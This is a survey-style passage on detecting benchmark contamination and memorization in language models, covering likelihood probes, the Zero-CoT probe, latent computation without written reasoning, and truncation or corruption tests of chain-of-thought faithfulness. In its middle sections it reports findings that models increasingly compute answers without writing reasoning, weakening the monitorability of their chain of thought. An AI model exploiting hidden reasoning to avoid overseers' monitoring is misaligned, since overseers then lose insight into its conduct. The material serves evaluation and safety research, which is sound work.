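Most of these probes assume that seen items are more familiar to a model than similar unseen ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested whether this holds for models trained to reason at length. They trained models on half the questions in each of six math and science benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025, then checked whether ten detection methods could tell the two halves apart. A developer would not normally publish the worked solutions it trained on, so the detection methods scored the models' own responses.

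In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary problems plus the test items, with solutions written by a stronger model. The fine-tuned model averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a version fine-tuned without the test items. Several likelihood tests could detect exposure to the test items at this stage. Three that need no reference model averaged an AUROC of 73%, and LiRA, which uses one, reached 89%. Methods that compare generated text were already close to chance.

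They then gave the contaminated model further reinforcement learning on problems that weren't from the tests. The middle columns of the table show detection before and after this step, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column is from a separate experiment on four finished reasoning models.

| Detection method | After fine-tuning on test items | After further reinforcement learning | Finished reasoning models |
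| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 52.2–65.6% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 55.2–62.6% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 54.7–62.4% |

Detection weakened much more than the score did. The contaminated model still scored 45.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but they compare it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. The clean model scored 40.5% after the same reinforcement learning, so the fairer estimate is 5.0 points. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the like-for-like difference fell only from 7.4 points to 6.3.

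Much of the model's advantage remained, so it had not simply forgotten the test items. Reinforcement learning had made it more confident on unseen questions as well, which narrowed the difference that likelihood tests measure. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model. In their theoretical analysis, clipping affects seen and unseen questions differently, which draws their likelihoods together. When they removed clipping, the loss test stayed almost as accurate as before. Because clipping is common, a developer could weaken the evidence of contamination without intending to.

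Test questions can also enter training for the first time during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from this in short training runs. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that likelihood tests are poorly suited to finding this contamination because RLVR doesn't train a model on stored solutions, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of any particular text. They instead ask the model for a solution, then for a different one, and compare how its uncertainty rises and falls over the two responses. If the two are very similar, the model may have settled on one reasoning path during training. This method improved AUROC by up to 30% over earlier methods, which were close to chance.

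In the experiment on finished reasoning models, Wang and colleagues added a final round of training on test questions with worked solutions. Scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, yet nearly all the detection methods did little better than chance. Wu and colleagues' partial-question probe averaged an AUROC of 50% to 57%, depending on the model.

The models' confidence had risen by a similar amount on both halves of each benchmark, so there was little difference for the probes to detect. As with the MuSR mysteries, some of the improvement may be real skill at this type of problem. How much is unknown, because Wang and colleagues did not train the same models on equally good solutions to other problems.

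### Interpreting positive and negative results

A positive result is most convincing when a model reproduces long, specific text that it could not have guessed but fails to do so on comparable new tests. Qwen's completions of MATH-500 meet that standard, which is enough to conclude that the problems or close copies were in its training data. Subtracting a particular number of points from its score would require further evidence.

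Statistical tests give weaker evidence, whether or not they flag a dataset. When Lau and colleagues set Min-K% to wrongly flag 5% of unseen datasets, it flagged only 13% of the seen ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 datasets were in a model's training data. At those rates, the test would flag about 13 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900, so more than three-quarters of its positive results would be wrong. Of the 942 datasets it did not flag, 87 (9%) would have been in the training data, barely below the 10% an auditor would have assumed without the test.

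*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a statement about a particular method and level of access, not as evidence that the training data was clean. A negative result would mean more if the same probe had detected, in the same model, planted test questions like those Wei, Li and colleagues propose. The questions would need to be planted at the training stage where the auditor suspects a leak, and the model probed after all the later stages, because a probe that finds them in a base model may miss them after reinforcement learning.

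## Comparing answers with and without written reasoning

Memory probes can show that a model has seen a test, but not how many of its correct answers came from memory, because it may still have worked through most of the problems step by step. Another approach is to make the model answer before it can write any steps and see which problems it still gets right.

### The Zero-CoT Probe

Lan and colleagues built the Zero-CoT Probe on this idea. An auditor forces the model to answer the original problems immediately, then does the same with variants that have new wording and numbers but need the same solution steps. A memorized answer helps only with the originals, so a statistical test checks whether the model did better on them than on the variants by more than chance would explain.

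Accuracy is the simplest way to score the answers. The auditor can instead measure consistency, the share of immediate answers that match the answer the same model gives after reasoning, which doesn't require an answer key. With an open model, the auditor can also measure the probability of the correct answer's first token, or the geometric mean of the probabilities of all its tokens. These probabilities can reveal a partial memory that is too weak to make the correct answer the model's first choice.

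For accuracy and consistency, Lan and colleagues use McNemar's test, which is based only on the pairs where the model got one version right and the other wrong. If the model has memorized nothing, these two outcomes should be about equally common. For probabilities, they resample the problems at random 10,000 times to see how reliably the originals get higher probabilities.

The first test of the probe used problems that two models had certainly seen. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math had openly trained them on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. GSM1K, which is newer than both models, served as a clean comparison. The table shows accuracy when the models had to answer immediately.

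| Model and problems | Originals | Paraphrases with the same numbers | Variants with new numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.5% | not tested | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 21.5% |

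On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math answered 372 of the 700 originals correctly and 247 of the variants. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 125, and on GSM1K the difference almost disappears. On the four familiar sets, 57% to 71% of the advantage remains after paraphrasing, so most of what is memorized is the content of a problem, not its exact wording. The probe's main strength is that it can still detect memorization after paraphrasing, which easily defeats n-gram searches and completion tests.

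On GSM1K, DeepSeek-Math scored 5.5 points higher on the variants. The GSM1K percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which fits a sample of 200 questions, not the 500 that the paper lists. With 200 questions, a difference of that size could be chance.

Lan and colleagues also contaminated two models on purpose. They split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, into two halves of 2,172. They paraphrased each problem in one half six times and trained Qwen2.5-Math on the paraphrases with full worked solutions, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They did the same to Qwen3 with questions on physics, chemistry, business and finance. These are the immediate answers afterwards:

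| Contaminated model | Trained half, originals | Trained half, variants | Held-out half, originals | Held-out half, variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 26.1% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 | 24.8% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 14.4% |

The probe detected the contamination in both models and did not flag the held-out halves. It worked even though the models had gone through reinforcement learning, which weakened the likelihood tests that Wang, Li and colleagues studied. However, Lan and colleagues contaminated the models partly through reinforcement learning, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues applied it after contamination, using unrelated problems. The probe might also weaken if reinforcement learning were applied that way.

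Qwen2.5-Math got 17.5% of the variants of trained problems right, but only 12.3% of the variants of held-out problems. Unless the held-out problems were harder, the model learned something in training that carried over to the new numbers, such as how to solve those particular problems. This gain is counted as ordinary ability, so the probe's gap of 8.6 points understates what the model gained from the leak.

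### From a p-value to a confidence score

The statistical test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this large an advantage on the originals if the model had memorized nothing. Lan and colleagues convert it into a Bayes factor (BF), which measures how many times more likely the data are if the benchmark is contaminated than if it is clean. They then convert the Bayes factor into a score, C, that they call Contamination Confidence:

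BF = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p is at most 1/e (about 0.37), and BF = 1 otherwise

C = BF / (BF + 1)

For p = 0.01, ln p is −4.605, so the denominator is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.125. That gives a BF of about 8 and a C of 8/9, or 0.89. For p = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, BF is about 2.5 and C is 0.71.

C leans towards contamination, so a C of 0.89 doesn't mean there is an 89% probability that the benchmark is contaminated. The formula gives an upper bound on the Bayes factor, so a p-value of 0.01 favors contamination by at most about 8 to 1, and the true ratio may be much lower. The conversion to C also assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test. If the auditor had started with a 10% probability, a Bayes factor of 8 would raise it only to 47%. C also can't fall below 0.5, even when a model does much better on the variants, so it can't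 provide evidence that a benchmark is clean.

Lan and colleagues say that C also measures how severe the contamination is, but their results on sample size undermine this. They ran the probe on the deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-Math with random subsets of Omni-MATH. With 50 problems, the model scored 28% on originals and 18% on variants, and C was 0.58. With 100 problems, both scores were unchanged, but C was 0.79. With 500 problems, the gap was slightly smaller (26.0% and 17.8%), but C was 0.999. The model was equally contaminated each time, so C rose only because larger samples gave more evidence of a gap. C computed from accuracy is therefore of little use on a test like AIME, which has 30 problems a year. C computed from token probabilities exceeded 0.85 with 50 problems, but auditors usually can't get those probabilities from a commercial model.

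The results for well-known models are less striking on the public test questions than on the practice sets. On MATH-500, GPT-4o answered 38.0% of originals and 32.9% of variants correctly, for a C of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, for a C of 0.55. Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI filtered its training data more aggressively for the newer model. They may be right, but a 2-point gap on 500 questions is too uncertain to show that GPT-5.1 has memorized less, let alone nothing.

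Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math could restore the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 questions. Here, however, its immediate accuracy was only 1.6 points higher on originals than on variants (34.0% and 32.4%). The average probability it gave to the correct answer was clearly higher on originals (0.33 compared with 0.26), so it retains some trace of the answers. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the comparison suggests that a model can memorize much of a test's text and still have only a weak direct link from the questions to the answers.

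### Whether memorized answers raise the reported score

Developers normally report scores with reasoning on, and memorized answers don't necessarily raise those scores. Qwen2.5-Math's 12-point advantage on the GSM8K originals vanished when it could reason in writing. Lan and colleagues describe this as reasoning masking the memorization. It also means that the memorized answers added essentially nothing to the score with reasoning, so that score would have been a fairly accurate predictor of how the model would do on new school arithmetic.

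This check covered only GSM8K, where accuracy had almost no room to improve. The deliberately contaminated models are a better guide to hard tests. Before contamination, Qwen2.5-Math solved only about 24% of the held-out half of Omni-MATH with reasoning, leaving many problems where memorization could help. Lan and colleagues report that after contamination, its accuracy with reasoning rose significantly on the trained half and stayed about the same on the held-out half. The Qwen3 experiment showed the same pattern.

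The gap in immediate answers is therefore a poor estimate of how much a score is inflated. It can be too high, as on GSM8K, where the gap was 12 points but the score was not inflated. It can also be too low if a model has memorized solutions that help only once it starts writing. That is possible here because the contaminated models had trained on complete solutions.

### Computing an answer without writing

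A correct immediate answer may also come from latent computation, which is why the probe needs variants. The share of immediate answers this explains depends on how much a model can compute without writing, and recent models can compute a lot.

The clearest evidence comes from problems that a model could not have memorized. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used a program to generate random arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. One example is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), which equals 2034, where // means dividing and rounding down. Without writing any steps, GPT-4 solved 10.5% of these problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46.8% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 53.2%. Because the expressions were random, the correct answers, apart from a few lucky guesses, had to come from computation inside the network.

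Greenblatt also wanted contest problems that the models hadn't memorized. He rejected MATH and past problems from AIME and the AMC (the easier contest that leads to it), because Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of them correctly without reasoning and did no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones. A model that was working out the answers should miss more of the hard ones. He then assembled 907 mostly easy problems, mainly from American middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian ones. On these, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without reasoning and 90.6% with it. Its success rate without reasoning fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

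This difficulty test is cruder than the Zero-CoT Probe because it has no matched variants and Opus 4.5 itself rated the difficulty. But it is hard to explain, except by memorization, why a model would answer more than 80% of past AIME problems without written reasoning and fewer than half of a set of much easier ones. The result also fits Anthropic's finding that its filters missed rephrased AIME questions in this model's training data.

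Text with no useful content can increase how much computation a model does before answering. When Greenblatt placed the numbers from 1 to 300 between a contest problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. When the prompt mentioned filler but included none, accuracy was only 45.8%, so the gain didn't come from the wording of the instructions. The likely explanation is that the network runs its layers at every extra token, and the answer can draw on all the results. This lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can do in sequence.

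GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no measurable gain from filler or repetition. For the models that do gain, zero-CoT accuracy depends partly on how the researcher lays out the prompt. An auditor comparing originals with variants therefore has to use the same layout for both, and should be careful about comparing the result with other researchers' results.

Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, including the need to write out reasoning on hard problems. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writing no steps, solved problems that AISI estimates would take strong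 contest students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. For comparison, AIME gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AISI article, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may not need 40 minutes of calculation. The student may spend most of that time looking for an idea that makes the rest short, and a model that has learned the idea from other problems can skip the search. That would be a real ability, because the method is general. But if the model had seen the problems themselves, the same figure would partly measure recall. Taken at face value, Opus 4.5's scores on past AIME problems would also have suggested that it could solve long problems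 without writing out its reasoning.

Much of the improvement seems to come from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do better without written reasoning when their base version has lower perplexity (predicts text more accurately). Some architectural changes help too. Better pretraining should therefore raise zero-CoT accuracy on seen and new problems alike. Only the gap between matched problems can be a sign of more contamination, since zero-CoT scores rising from one generation of models to the next are not a sign of it by themselves.

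### Chaining facts from memory

Arithmetic problems test computation on numbers in the prompt. Two-hop questions test whether a model can combine memorized facts, using one to find another. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model has learned both facts from its training data, but probably not their combination, so to answer correctly without written reasoning it must recall the facts and combine them internally.

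Shortcuts can make this kind of test unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which appears near Johansson's name in many documents, so a model could answer correctly without working out the year. They exclude questions whose starting point (here, Johansson) and answer may have appeared together in training.

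*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts that can't have appeared together in pretraining. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could combine a made-up fact with a real one, but not two made-up facts. The success is good evidence of latent reasoning, because no document could have contained the answer. The failure may reflect how models store facts from fine-tuning more than a general inability to combine them.

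Models have since improved at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt built questions from real facts that rarely appear together, with enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, got 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to write the start of the model's reply and count any response that contained reasoning text as wrong, and he notes a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

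Recall and latent computation often work together. The model needed both to answer these questions correctly, so its correct answers can't be attributed to just one of them.

### The same problems in 11 languages

Liu and colleagues looked for latent computation in three smaller reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and asked whether it depended on language. They used 250 GSM8K problems and the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, translated from English into 10 other languages. They had each model write out its reasoning, then cut the text off at various points and made it answer.

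A model that answers correctly from partial reasoning may just be copying an answer it has already written. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate a latent reasoning score that discounts such cases:

score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning the model can see, a(r) is its accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible text. A model that always answers correctly before the answer appears in its reasoning would score close to 1.

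The largest model scored 0.53 on the school problems and 0.06 on AIME in English, and 0.30 and 0.00 in Swahili. With no reasoning text at all, it solved about a fifth of the school problems on a single attempt in several widely used languages, including English, French and Chinese. On AIME, these models rarely had the answer before writing it down. Given what AISI found with GPT-6 Astra, this conclusion applies only to models of this size and generation.

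A low score can also mislead, because it may mean only that a model states its answer early. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model made from the same base model, solved more problems from partial reasoning but scored only 0.11 on the English school problems. It tends to write the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and then keep checking it, and the formula gives no credit after that.

To separate latent computation from recall, Liu and colleagues edited the school problems that a model had solved without reasoning text. As described earlier, when they changed a number, the models still produced the old answer about 30% of the time. The unchanged answers already make that figure a loose upper bound on memorization, and it is looser still because the models had ten attempts at each problem and a single old answer counted as a match.

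The old answer also came up more often in Swahili than in English. For the smallest model, it appeared in 52% of cases in Swahili and 31% in English. Training data surely contains fewer copies of these problems in Swahili, so memory of the Swahili text is an unlikely cause. The model may have linked the meaning of the English problem to its answer, or it may have read the Swahili poorly and missed the changed number.

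When Liu and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the largest model still answered 81% of the English ones correctly without reasoning. They take this as evidence against memorization, but it is evidence only against memory of the exact wording. In experiments by Lan and colleagues, more than half of the advantage from memorized answers remained after paraphrasing, so changing the numbers is a more informative test than rewording.

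### When writing helps a model remember

Written reasoning can help a model recall facts from training as well as compute. Suppose a two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Once the model has written that Tesla died at 86, it only has to recall element 86. Results from Greenblatt suggest that retrieval is the harder part of such questions. When he put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly without reasoning, and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

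Written reasoning could even help with a question that needs only one fact, such as how old Tesla was when he died. A model might fail to produce 86 immediately but write that Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943, and then work out the age. It might also write other facts about Tesla's last years that make it more likely to recall the right number. Or the extra tokens might help regardless of their content, as filler does. In each case, comparing results with reasoning on and off would show a gain from reasoning, although the model had learned all the relevant information in training.

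In the two-by-two table, zero-CoT accuracy on seen problems therefore measures only what a model can recall without writing, and the reasoning gain reflects recall as well as computation. This hardly matters on a test of knowledge, where recall is the ability being tested. It matters much more when the model is recalling a leaked solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models on many copies of MATH, and nearly all of the apparent reasoning in those models' answers was recall.

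Researchers can test for this by measuring the recall gap with reasoning off and with reasoning on. If the gap shrinks with reasoning on, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, the model has little need for the memorized answers. If the gap grows, the written reasoning helps the model remember the test. To learn whether the content of the reasoning matters, researchers can add a third condition that replaces it with the same amount of filler. The variants must require a different solution, not just new numbers.

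## Cutting short or altering the written reasoning

Forcing an immediate answer removes all the written reasoning. Researchers can also remove only part of it, or alter it, and see whether the answer changes. This tests how much the answer depends on the text. It doesn't directly test memory, although a model that doesn't need its own written steps may already have known the answer.

### Three changes to one trace

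Suppose a model solves the book problem in four steps:

1. The stack is 12 inches thick, and each inch holds 80 pages.
2. The stack has 12 × 80 = 960 pages.
3. There are 6 books, and 960 ÷ 6 = 160.
4. The answer is 160.

A researcher can stop the model after step 2 and ask for the answer. If the model replies 160, it didn't need to write steps 3 and 4, though it may have done the division internally. Stopping after step 1 is a harder test, because that step only restates the question.

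Another option is to delete step 2 and keep the rest. The model will probably still answer 160, because steps 3 and 4 contain that number. But the model may have needed step 2 to write step 3, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that step 2 was useless.

The researcher can also change the correct 960 in step 2 to 900, cut everything after it, and let the model continue. A model that relies on the text will divide 900 by 6 and answer 150. A model that answers 160 has ignored or corrected the mistake. It may have remembered the answer or multiplied 12 by 80 again, since it can still see the question.

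*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests of whether a model uses its written reasoning, one that cuts the reasoning short and one that inserts a mistake into it. Deleting single steps is a variation on these tests. Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not an option and chose 4.67%.

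How much the model depended on its written reasoning varied greatly between tests. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. LogiQA, a logic test, ranked second to AQuA in how much the answers depended on the written reasoning, yet reasoning raised the model's accuracy there by only 1 point. The accuracy gain from reasoning is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on it, because written reasoning can turn right answers into wrong ones as well as correct wrong ones.

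Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answer less often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for a 13-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without writing out its reasoning.

### How early the answer appears

Reasoning models write much longer traces than the roughly four sentences that Lanham and colleagues typically worked with, so there is more to cut. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B partway through its solutions to MATH-500. The model is small and was trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning, it still solved more than 90% when given the first three-quarters of that reasoning, about 75% when given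 the first half, and nearly 50% when given the first quarter.

The full reasoning averaged 2,391 tokens, so a quarter of it is about 600 tokens. That is enough for a complete solution to many of these problems, and some of the remaining text may already have contained the answer.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured how much of its reasoning a model has written when its answer stops changing. Their answer convergence ratio is the share of sentences written by that point, so an answer that settles at the seventh of ten sentences has a ratio of 0.7. For a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, the most common ratio was near 0 on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual lookup. It was about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and close to 0.9 on AIME 2024 and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

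A model can converge on a wrong answer. In one GSM8K problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and then earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the model must find how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. The model settled on 12 and then double-checked it, but after 12 years the owner has only broken even, so the profit starts in year 13.

An answer that repeats for a while may not be final either. When Liu and Wang stopped the same model as soon as it had given the same answer several times in a row, its accuracy rose slightly on NaturalQuestions, from 35.0% to 38.4%. But it fell from 91.0% to 55.0% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME, so the later reasoning clearly helped on hard problems.

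Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, report much earlier answers. They collected 1,880 correct traces from four models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and the distilled model that Han and colleagues used) on GSM8K and MATH-500. They stopped each trace after every step and defined its redundancy as

ρ = 1 − k*/N

where N is the number of steps and k* is the smallest number of opening steps from which the model gives the correct answer. Average redundancy was between 61% and 93%, depending on the model and test. In six of the eight combinations, a single step was enough for at least half of the traces.

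This measure makes answers appear to arrive earlier than the convergence ratio does. It counts the first stop that produces a correct answer, even if the answer changes at the next stop, so a trace with 60 steps has 60 chances for a lucky guess. The first stop comes after one step, so the measure can't distinguish a problem that needs one step from a problem that needs none.

Redundancy also depends on how much a model writes after solving the problem. If the model in the book example can answer after two of its four steps, redundancy is 50%. If it then adds 16 steps of checking, redundancy rises to 90%, although the model still needed only the first two steps to find the answer. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps for a problem about the domain of log x². It found in the first step that the domain is every number except 0, which settles the answer, and went over this again in the other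 85. On a base-conversion problem, the same model needed all 45 of its steps.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that the excess arises because developers usually reward reasoning models for a correct answer, however long the reasoning. Suppose a problem requires K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. If a model stops after M attempts, there is a (1 − p)ᴹ chance that all of them failed, so more attempts can only help. In this idealized setting, no policy with a finite average length is optimal. Actual training runs limit length, so the theorem doesn't predict how long traces will be, but it offers an explanation for long, idle endings that doesn't involve memorized answers.

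### Deleted steps and copied answers

In a separate test, Zhai and colleagues deleted one step at a time and kept the rest of the trace. A step counted as critical if deleting it changed the answer. The highest share of critical steps was 8.9%, for Qwen3 on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-R1, 62 of 743 steps were critical on MATH-500 and none of 698 on GSM8K.

These numbers are weak evidence about whether the model needed the steps to find the answer, because the answer usually remains at the end of the trace. In another of their experiments, the judge saw only the last 5% of each correct QwQ-32B trace and recovered the answer every time.

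Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen2.5-3B complete solutions to GSM8K problems with mistakes in the first, middle or last third. These solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 160." Mistakes in the first two thirds did not lower accuracy, while mistakes in the last third lowered it by 76 points. Most of that drop depended on the answer line, not on the reasoning before it. When Garcia removed the line and repeated the test, mistakes in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and mistakes in the middle third lowered it most, by about 6 points.

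Garcia then combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Supplied text | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reasoning, correct answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted reasoning, correct answer line | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong answer line | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted reasoning, wrong answer line | 2% | 4.7% |

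Both models mostly copied the answer line. When that line was correct, corrupting the reasoning barely lowered accuracy, so in an ordinary corruption test even sound reasoning would have seemed to have little effect on the answer. But the models could use the reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B solved only 6% of the problems from the question alone, but 58% when given the correct steps without an answer line.

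Larger models are less likely to follow a wrong answer line. On one version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B copied 59% of the wrong answers, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 copied 30% and Qwen2.5-32B copied 1%. This doesn't make the deletion test reliable for larger models, because a model that would reject a wrong final answer can still repeat a correct one, and the final answer in Zhai and colleagues' traces was always correct.

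Garcia recommends checking how well the model answers from the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the text, and testing mistakes at every position. Repeating the test without the answer line shows how much of the effect comes from copying. The replacement text also needs care, because one placeholder sentence that mentioned verifying the computation led Qwen2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

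### Wrong steps on easy and hard tasks

Cutting the trace immediately after a mistake removes any correct answer line further down. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had solved in at least three steps. They inserted a mistake a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, then made the model continue from there. They counted an error as propagated if the model followed the mistake to a wrong answer.

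Errors propagated in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied on the text more where its accuracy was lower. On BBH's multistep arithmetic, wrong numbers propagated 64.5% of the time.

Differences in the kinds of mistake inserted could have produced this pattern. The mistakes in GSM8K solutions were wrong numbers or operations, while those in most of the other tests were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Some of the propagation on MMLU and BBH may therefore be answer copying again. But when Jia and Mu inserted similar false statements into GSM8K solutions, only 6.5% propagated, so copying alone doesn't explain the difference between tasks.

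A regression attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of mistake. These percentages exclude the variation it couldn't explain, so they don't show that difficulty determines nearly every outcome. The kind of mistake also mattered a great deal in some cases. On multistep arithmetic, false statements propagated 18.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for wrong numbers.

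The BBH figure is probably too high as well. In a random sample that two people labeled by hand, errors propagated in 24% of BBH cases, 15% of MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The benchmarks rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was much more resistant, at 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the same benchmarks. Jia and Mu think that training for reasoning taught the DeepSeek model to check its steps. If so, a reasoning model that ignores an inserted mistake may have redone the calculation, so ignoring the mistake doesn't show that the model could answer without reasoning.

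The results on easy tasks don't show recall either. Gemma may have recalled the answers to GSM8K problems, or the arithmetic may have been easy enough to redo without the written reasoning. Jia and Mu acknowledge that difficulty may itself reflect how often similar material appears in training data.

### Accuracy against reasoning length

Early-stopping results are easiest to compare when you plot the model's accuracy against the share of the reasoning it is given. A curve that starts high and stays flat means later text adds little, while a steep one means the model can't answer until it has written most of its reasoning.

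Garcia found steep curves by stopping two small models while they were writing their own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems:

| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

After the first step, the two models could answer only 3.5% and 4.1% of the problems they eventually solved. They generally didn't have the answer before they started to reason, though they readily copied one from a finished solution. However, the absolute scores are surprisingly low compared with the 91.1% mentioned earlier for Qwen-7B, so Garcia's setup may have missed correct answers at every stage.

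Zhai and colleagues' models, by contrast, could often answer GSM8K problems after one step. All four were reasoning models, and three were much larger. Each step had to contain at least 12 words, so one step could cover several lines of arithmetic. The shape of a curve depends on the model and how researchers divide the text, as well as on the problems.

The curve is generally steeper for harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps before it could give the correct answer on the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 19.0 on the hardest.

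Comparing finished solutions of different lengths doesn't isolate the effect of extra reasoning. When Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 attempts by length, accuracy rose from 80.0% in the shortest tenth to a peak of 93.3%, then fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. The drop doesn't show that extra reasoning made the model worse, because harder problems also lead to longer attempts. Stopping the same attempt at different points avoids this confound by holding the problem fixed.

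### What a flat curve can show

A curve may be flat because the model remembers the answer, because the problem is easy enough to solve by latent computation (in the few steps the network can perform internally), or because the model wrote the answer early and spent the rest of the trace checking it.

Researchers can search the text for answers written early. In Liu and colleagues' multilingual study, Nemotron-32B averaged 43% accuracy across all stopping points on the English AIME problems, compared with 18% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But as on the school problems, Nemotron had usually already written down the answers it got right, so its higher accuracy is weak evidence that it had them in advance.

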